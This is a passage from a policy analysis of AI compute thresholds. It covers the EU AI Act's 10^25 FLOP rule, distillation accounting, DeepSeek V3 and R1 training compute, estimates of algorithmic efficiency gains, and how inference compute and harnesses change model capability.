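If only the answers it kept counted, the total would be about 9.3 × 10^24 and the developer would owe no notification.

The rules are much more lenient on distillation, because they count the compute used to generate the training data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a developer used Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of private training data for the 8-billion-parameter model. Generating the tokens would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the small model's own pre-training, and this would count. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model would not, so the small model's total would be about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. A developer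 who distils another company's model may not know that model's size, and would then have to guess how much compute generating the data took.

The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. The developer's duties for its flagship model therefore arguably extend to some of the smaller versions it derives from that model, but not to a competitor's copy.

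Compute estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. That error is tolerable for a filter and small compared with the uncertainty about what a given amount of compute can achieve. Checking the figure is a bigger problem. Outsiders can often estimate pre-training compute from a model's size and data, but only the developer knows how many answers it generated and threw away. Counting only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler propose, would be easier to audit but would miss more of the work that makes recent models capable.

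### The powers meant to outlast the number

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's parameters and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, whatever its training compute. The Commission can also amend these criteria, according to Article 52 as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The developer must comply once the Commission informs it of the designation, and must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

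A model can be designated only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so this standard also rises as those models improve. A specialised model such as AlphaFold 2 cannot be designated because it is not general-purpose.

The second power lets the Commission change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act. This is a form of secondary law that the European Parliament and member states can block. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the number over time.

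As far as public sources show, the Commission had used neither power by early December 2026, though it had heard arguments for changing the threshold. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law, which produced the Digital Omnibus. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

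*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal Commission note from early 2026 that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. It was unclear whether the Commission would still work on the criteria in 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. The order of priorities is a little worrying for anyone who expects capability to decouple from compute, because raising the threshold mainly reduces the Commission's workload, while clearer criteria would help it find capable models that took little compute to train.

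### How many models cross the line

In 2025 two researchers forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They used a dataset of notable models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, to model how each year's releases would spread across different amounts of training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. With 90% confidence, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They also expected each year to add more models above each threshold than the year before.

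Epoch AI also projected the number of notable models above 10^26, using trends in investment and in how developers divide compute among models. Its median projection is 10 such models by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. If the count grew at a constant percentage rate between those years, it would reach about 45 in 2028, at the bottom of the other forecast's range. The two forecasts rely on much of the same data, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

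The latest usable count dates from June 2025, when Epoch had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. Reaching the forecast range by the end of 2028 would take another 21 to 79 models a year. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months, which fits that pace but is also a prediction. No comparable count was available for 10^26.

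If capability decouples from training compute, counts of models above the threshold would also become less reliable. When a developer keeps its training compute secret, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's performance, using benchmark scores for language models and user preferences for image and video models. This method will tend to overstate the compute of a strong model trained with little compute, and may wrongly place it above the threshold.

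A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a steady number of new models each year. The same two researchers forecast that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Epoch already uses a moving definition in its *Data on AI Models*, where a model counts as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

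A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady, but it can exempt dangerous ones. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, which is now 10^26 FLOP and doubles every six months. The threshold would rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, exempting a new model trained with 5 × 10^25. But if better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, that model would match one trained with about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP two years earlier, and so outperform the best model the threshold originally covered.

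A fixed line would still catch it, along with a growing number of models that nobody considers advanced any more. Which line is better depends on whether the regulator wants to watch the leaders or to control a particular level of danger. With a relative line, a developer cannot know whether it is above the line if the size of the largest run is secret. The Commission could solve this by publishing the line, because developers above 10^25 already send it their figures.

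The Act combines the two approaches by using a fixed number for the presumption and a comparison with the current leading models for the rebuttal. A company with an unremarkable model can avoid the heavier duties without waiting for a new threshold, but the Commission has to examine each case.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

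The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that it went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The other set asked about copyright and training data. Virkkunen put the number of recipients at about 20, and Mondaq at more than 30.

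The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work, and its *Call for participants* later invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models. By early December, the Commission had not issued a fine, forced a withdrawal or published a decision on a rebuttal. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this is little evidence of how strict the Commission will be. The safety requests went to leading companies, several of them widely known, so they do not show that the Office can find a capable model whose developer never notified it.

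### What the extra flexibility costs

If compute continues to track capability, the European system does about as well as a compute threshold alone, with some added paperwork. If the link weakens, a threshold alone catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones. Letting developers rebut the classification deals with the harmless ones reasonably well, because their developers have good reason to come forward. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office still depends partly on developers' own definitions of safety and of a conclusive test. That dependence matters in a rebuttal because the developer chooses which results to present.

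Designation is harder, because a developer below 10^25 doesn't have to notify the AI Office and has no reason to volunteer. The 10^23 threshold helps, since the Office can ask for the technical documentation of most models above it. Models released openly and free of charge are exempt until they count as having systemic risk. Some capable copies trained with little compute will be exempt for this reason, but the Office can download and test them.

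All of this work needs staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) called the Commission under-resourced for classifying models and warned that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine the threshold. The Stack reported in July 2025 that Epoch had counted at least 201 models above 10^23, which leaves roughly 170 between 10^23 and 10^25. If a first screening took one person two weeks per model, screening those 170 once would occupy seven or eight people for a year, about a fifth of the unit, before any thorough testing.

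The Act leaves developers less certain of their obligations than a compute threshold alone would. With only a threshold, a company planning a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would know that it faced no further obligations. Under the Act, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk even after the company has released it and sold it to customers. A company above the threshold must start complying before it knows whether its rebuttal will succeed. The guidelines reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

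These drawbacks seem worth accepting because the Commission can respond to a dangerous model below the threshold without waiting for a new law, which a regulator limited to a fixed threshold cannot do. But this advantage depends on the Commission examining models below the threshold. The Commission has made no designations and has not settled the criteria for making them, so the European threshold has so far worked much like a fixed threshold with an appeals process.

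## DeepSeek and the falling compute cost of a given capability

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that anyone can download. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and cost under $6 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that was much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published enough information to calculate its training compute, which many leading developers keep secret. The total is below every legal threshold aimed at the largest models.

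### V3's training compute

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the US order and California's law. It was also less than a tenth of what Meta used five months earlier to train Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat.

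DeepSeek's hardware would also have fallen below the US order's reporting threshold for clusters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the whole cluster had about 2% of the threshold speed.

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, which implies that each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, or a third of its rated speed, as is normal for a large run. But all these numbers come from DeepSeek, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people doubt them. Regulators would face the same problem with any developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report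 themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

DeepSeek saved money by reducing the number of operations in training and by running them faster, but only the first lowers a FLOP count. The reduction came from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, the same training data would have required 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the actual amount. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. Those changes cut time and cost but not the number of operations, so they do not affect whether a model crosses a legal threshold set in FLOP.

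The published cost of $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (trial runs that test one design choice at a time). It also excludes salaries and what DeepSeek paid for its chips. After pre-training, DeepSeek improved V3 with outputs from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours it lists for that stage are almost certainly too few to include training the R1-series model.

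The figure is a fair estimate of what repeating the run would cost someone who already had DeepSeek's design and data, but a poor estimate of what DeepSeek spent developing the model. The omission matters less for the legal thresholds, because the European rules don't count failed experiments either.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's pre-trained base, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe. They gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model generated 16 answers, the program scored them, and the researchers adjusted the model towards the answers that scored above the average of their group:

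weight of an answer = (its score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems at least occasionally.

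After 10,400 rounds of this training, with 32 problems in each, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students. The finished R1, which also went through ordinary fine-tuning, scored 79.8%. OpenAI reported 79.2% for its reasoning model, o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

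Some of these problems may have leaked into the training data. The 2025 edition of the competition is a cleaner test, because it took place after DeepSeek had collected the base model's data. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 problems, and o1 solved 80%.

All of R1's additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total, and cost $294,000 at the same rental price. If the chips worked as fast as they had in pre-training, that is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The real number is probably lower, since chips tend to be less efficient when they generate answers. Training V3 and R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

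A cloud company that saw only the chip-hours could not have told whether the model crossed the European threshold of 10^25 operations. At full rated speed, the 2.9 million chip-hours used for the two models could have performed about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, and the maximum would be higher with 8-bit arithmetic, for which the rated speed is higher. The company's billing records would still have been enough to rule out a run of 10^26 operations.

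The extra 5% of compute improved performance much more on some tasks than on others. The ordinary version of V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, and R1 doubled that. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, R1 scored 90.8% against V3's 88.5%. A regulator predicting R1's abilities from its training compute would have been badly wrong about mathematics but close on general knowledge.

### Copying a stronger model

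DeepSeek then used R1 to improve smaller models from other companies, including Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated by R1, and fine-tuned the smaller models on them for two or three passes. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total, so the formula gives a rough estimate of the compute used.

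| Model | FLOP for the copying step, three passes | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | None | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^20 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 5.4 × 10^20 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | None | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

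The 32-billion-parameter model gained most of R1's mathematical ability with less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. The smallest model scored well above GPT-4o in competition mathematics but below it in science and coding, so a single test can be a poor guide to a model's overall ability.

These totals exclude the compute that Alibaba and Meta used to pre-train the smaller models, and the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. European rules would count the compute used to generate the examples, which was at least 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and more if R1 produced many answers that DeepSeek discarded. Even with that included, the total for the 32-billion-parameter model is far below 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the European threshold for general-purpose models. A company that trained a model of unknown size this way would therefore not become its legal provider.

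Unlike a better training method, distillation requires someone to build a stronger model first. Every distilled model that Guo and colleagues tested scored worse than R1 on all the tests they report. They also tried to match distillation without a teacher by applying over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model of the same size reached 72.6%. They conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the present limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

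So distillation mostly spreads existing capability. It can still help a follower compete at the frontier, because a developer that gets part of the way by copying can use its own compute for the rest. Guo and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to their distilled models, but they expect it would have improved them substantially.

A developer may not know how much it has copied from other models. DeepSeek says V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. No compute rule would assign any of OpenAI's training compute to V3 for this, and it is hard to see how one could. Ansari lists distillation as one way around a compute threshold, and says regulators have no technical means of detecting it.

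### How fast the cost falls

V3 alone can't show how fast algorithms improve. It needed about 11.5 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later. If better algorithms across the whole field explained that gap, efficiency would be improving about 350-fold a year, which is implausibly fast. More likely, Meta chose a simple design that used more compute, while DeepSeek accepted a more complicated one to use less. Researchers need data from many models to estimate a trend, and even then their estimates differ widely.

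**About 3× a year.** The best-known figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho and other researchers published in 2024. They started from a scaling law for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of either can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had seen more data, and that these "effective" parameters and data grow exponentially with the year of publication. If effective parameters grow at a rate a and effective data at a rate b, the compute needed for a given error shrinks by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. Their data cover pre-training from 2012 to 2023, and the fitted factor is about 3.

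Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists a guess of 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3× a year that researchers derived from the falling prices of open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The nine-month doubling used earlier for Llama 3.1 405B equals 2.5× a year.

**Somewhat higher, perhaps 6×.** Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability from test results instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed models and benchmarks on one scale:

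expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and with a slope of 1, a model one unit better should score 73%. This lets them compare models that never took the same test, without assuming that capability depends on compute or the date. They then estimated efficiency gains that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them, as a rate of 6× a year would be.

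The highest estimate is 16× to 60× a year, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line only through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute.

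Much of the disagreement is about what to count. R1 doubled V3's AIME score with 5% more compute, but a study of pre-training alone would miss that improvement. If a few developers pull ahead of the rest, a trend line through the models that use the least compute will also fall faster than one through typical models. Developers can catch up partly by training on a stronger model's outputs, which reduces the compute they need themselves. An analyst who knows only how much compute they used will attribute that reduction to better algorithms.

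Some of the difference is probably error. Developers may tune recent models to do well on popular benchmarks, or accidentally train them on leaked questions. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is now used at inference.

How much algorithms seem to contribute also depends on the performance target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains in an analysis of image-recognition models. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. For a hard target, early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms seem to contribute nearly everything. A single capability score hides some of the differences between tasks. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their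 overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. That would affect who benefits, because a developer can keep a good dataset to itself, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm.

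The effect on a legal threshold is easy to calculate. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/r^t after t years. It will take a tenth of C after ln 10 ÷ ln r years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until a 10^26 capability costs 10^25 | Until it costs as much as V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | Until it costs 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
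| 3× | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 16× | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, a legislature has time to notice that its threshold is out of date and change it, but at 16× or more it probably doesn't. MLex reported calls to revise the European threshold in August 2025, and eight months later the Commission had not committed to a revision. In eight months, the compute needed would halve at 3× a year and fall fifteenfold at 60×.

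The highest rate, 60× a year, is hard to believe for long if it means training from scratch. Two years at that rate would reduce V3's training compute by a factor of 3,600, to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H800 could perform in a month at the speed it ran for V3. The rate is more plausible if it describes copying stronger models, since the distilled models in DeepSeek's table needed about that much compute. Regulators should therefore plan for the high rates where strong models are available to copy, and for rates closer to the low ones elsewhere.

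### Whether the biggest spenders still get there first

More than a year before V3, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) answered the objection that cheaper training makes compute policy pointless, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. This defence comes from within the compute-governance camp, to which Heim belongs, but it is a good one.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" separates two effects of more efficient training. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance each year, including for the richest developers. When a method makes training three times cheaper, a small company can match last year's best model, while a large company can apply the same method to its larger budget and build something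 better, so the large company keeps finding new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

Their model measures training cost in dollars, so it includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. In one example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. AI chips doubled their performance per dollar roughly every two years, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of 2.7 came from using fewer operations or using the chips better. Cheaper chips widen access without moving any AI model below a FLOP threshold, so they are much less of a problem for the law than better algorithms are.

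Even if the argument is right about who comes first, a government may have very little time. Suppose a leader has k times as much compute as a follower, and both have the same methods. By the erosion formula, the follower reaches the leader's current capability after ln k ÷ ln r years. A tenfold advantage in compute gives a head start of 2.1 years at 3× a year and about seven months at 60×. A leader can lengthen its head start by increasing its compute faster than its followers do. If its advantage rose from tenfold to fortyfold, its head start at 3× a year would increase from 2.1 years to 3.4.

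Pilz and colleagues draw a suitably limited conclusion, that oversight of the largest investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to prepare defences. They also describe several conditions that would shorten it or make it useless:

- Performance can hit a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, and then followers catch up completely.
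- Some capabilities may favour attackers. A very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.
- A leader can publish its weights, or a thief can steal them, and then nobody else has to pay for the training.

DeepSeek's record fits the theory of Pilz and colleagues badly in one respect, because DeepSeek had less compute than Meta but a more efficient design. Pilz and colleagues first assume that all developers have the same methods, then suggest that in practice the largest investors will have better ones, because they hire more researchers and keep discoveries secret. With equal methods and efficiency gains of 3× a year, Llama 3.1 405B's 11.5-fold advantage in training compute should have kept it ahead of V3 for 2.2 years, but the lead lasted five months. Meta may not have been the most efficient of the large developers, and those that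 keep their compute secret could have been well ahead of both Meta and DeepSeek.

### Gains that need scale

The performance effect would be stronger if the best methods worked only at large scale, since smaller developers could not use them. Sanderson and colleagues looked for such methods. They call an improvement compute-dependent if it helps little at small scale and a lot at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. They measure each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one.

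Using published results, they classify some of the most important inventions as compute-dependent. These include the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and mixture-of-experts. They attribute a gain of 20× to 50× to the transformer and about 7× to mixture-of-experts. The compute-independent improvements include better ways to encode word order and to organise memory use during training.

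They then trained small language models at two sizes to test the distinction. Together, the compute-independent methods gave gains of up to 3.5× at these scales. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. This trend fits their theory, but they did not train anything near the size of a commercial model. The claim that compute-dependent methods bring large benefits at large scale still depends on the published cases.

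Even if the claim is correct, "large scale" may be too small to protect the leaders. Sanderson and colleagues say that mixture-of-experts helps most in models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A university laboratory doesn't train at that scale, but DeepSeek and many other companies far below the legal thresholds do.

DeepSeek had a similar experience with reinforcement learning. Its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the method started to work at 32 billion. A later attempt did work with a different 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So the minimum size depends on the starting model and is not very high.

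Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, and that governments should also monitor algorithmic research. One proposal for an international halt includes measures to slow that research directly.

### How far behind the open models were

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a downloadable one that matches it. It matters because a downloadable model removes the compute barrier for everybody at once. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched the December 2024 version of o1 on mathematics. The lag was about one month from that version, which DeepSeek used for comparison, or about four months from the first version, which OpenAI released in September. V3 matched the May 2024 version of GPT-4o after seven months. A week after its release, R1 tied with o1 for first place in the style-adjusted ranking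 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers.

These are DeepSeek's best cases, on tests that DeepSeek mostly chose and ran. Developers can also hold a model back before release, which would make the true lag longer than the public one. Still, a lag of a few months is much closer to the head start implied by high estimates of efficiency growth than to the two years or more that a tenfold compute advantage would give if efficiency grew 3× a year. Copying, hidden differences in method and smaller differences in compute could all have contributed to the short lag.

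Ho and colleagues put such gaps on a common scale. They find that the best models improved by about 0.55 capability units a year, so a model 0.2 units behind is a bit over four months behind. In late 2025 the ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were all within about 0.2 units of each other. Being one of the largest spenders therefore helped a developer reach the leading group much more than it helped it get ahead of the others there.

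### What a compute report could have told officials

The US order would not have required anyone to report V3 or R1. The training runs were too small, the cluster was too slow, and DeepSeek was a foreign company using its own chips, so the proposed cloud rule would not have applied either. The European rules would have classified V3 as a general-purpose model, since its training compute was more than thirty times the 10^23 FLOP threshold. But DeepSeek released it openly, which exempts it from the documentation duty, so the Commission would have had to notice the model on its own and designate it.

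Reports from the largest developers would still have helped governments judge how long a new capability was likely to stay limited to a few developers. The head start in years is ln k ÷ ln r, where k is the leader's advantage in compute and r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Governments can't learn k from public sources when companies keep their training runs secret. With advance notice of a run thirty times the size of V3, officials would know that followers of DeepSeek's size might need about three years to match the result if r were 3, or ten months if it were 60. They could use that time to test the model and prepare for the copies.

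The range is wide because compute reports don't include r. To narrow it, a government has to regularly test models trained with little compute and see how quickly they match what models trained with much more could do a year earlier. Those tests are also the only practical way to find a model like R1's 32-billion-parameter copy, whose final training step took less than a thousandth of V3's compute.

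## Reasoning models and compute spent after training

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps use compute every time someone runs the model, and a user can often get a better answer by paying for more of them. A training-compute figure is fixed when training ends, so a regulator can't learn from it how much compute anyone will later use on a task.

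### From o1 to fifty-million-token tasks

OpenAI announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 did better on the AIME mathematics competition both when it had more reinforcement learning and when it spent longer on each problem. With one attempt per problem, this first version solved 74%. With the same weights, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

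The benefit of extra attempts depended heavily on the task. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. In an international programming contest, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, above the gold-medal line, with 10,000. Extra attempts help most when something can pick out the right answer, as a contest judge does.

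Newer models can make use of far more compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on hard problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limit. When a model's working text grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it learned whether each one was right. They also used AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, some with limits of 100 million tokens.

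Scores in research mathematics, command-line work and expert knowledge kept rising well past the usual compute budgets. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a test with a small budget understates recent progress.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. This roughly sevenfold increase took 20 times the inference compute and no additional training compute.

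These figures are estimates from fitted curves. The models also received automatic feedback from the software when they succeeded, which is fairly realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, but less so for a chemist who must wait weeks for a laboratory result.

### The same model in a different harness

A model's results also depend on its harness, the software that passes it information, stores its memory and carries out its actions. A good harness can improve performance without new training, and sometimes with less inference compute.

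The clearest example is from September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses the foundation used. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness carries over the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

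| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, at a lower cost. On the combinations of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the other harness. Astra no longer had to work out the game again at every move, so a regulator measuring inference compute would have seen use fall as performance rose.

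Two months earlier, OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official setup understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

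This is also a problem for capability testing, the main alternative to compute thresholds. An official who used only the Standard harness would have missed more than a third of the available score. Comparisons between models are also misleading when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, including in TNW's own launch coverage.

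### Ord's two scenarios

In an early paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the consequences for regulation depend on whether developers use the extra inference compute for customers' tasks or for training the next model.

**Spending it in deployment.** Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing a model that uses extra inference compute with one that had more pre-training. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

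effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute (four orders of magnitude more), the formula predicts that it will perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. A model at a tenth of the European threshold would then match one at ten times the old American threshold. The multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the studies behind the formula, so the equivalent training compute could be between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

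A user could use 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on a few important problems and the normal amount on everything else. This would be hard to address in law, because compute thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, and here the danger depends on how someone uses the model.

Ord acknowledged that the main limit on his argument is that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference compute achieves nothing, and raising the plateau takes substantial research. He doubted that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the compute on a model of GPT-4's level. But he thought developers were improving quickly, and he cited OpenAI's o3, which had used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

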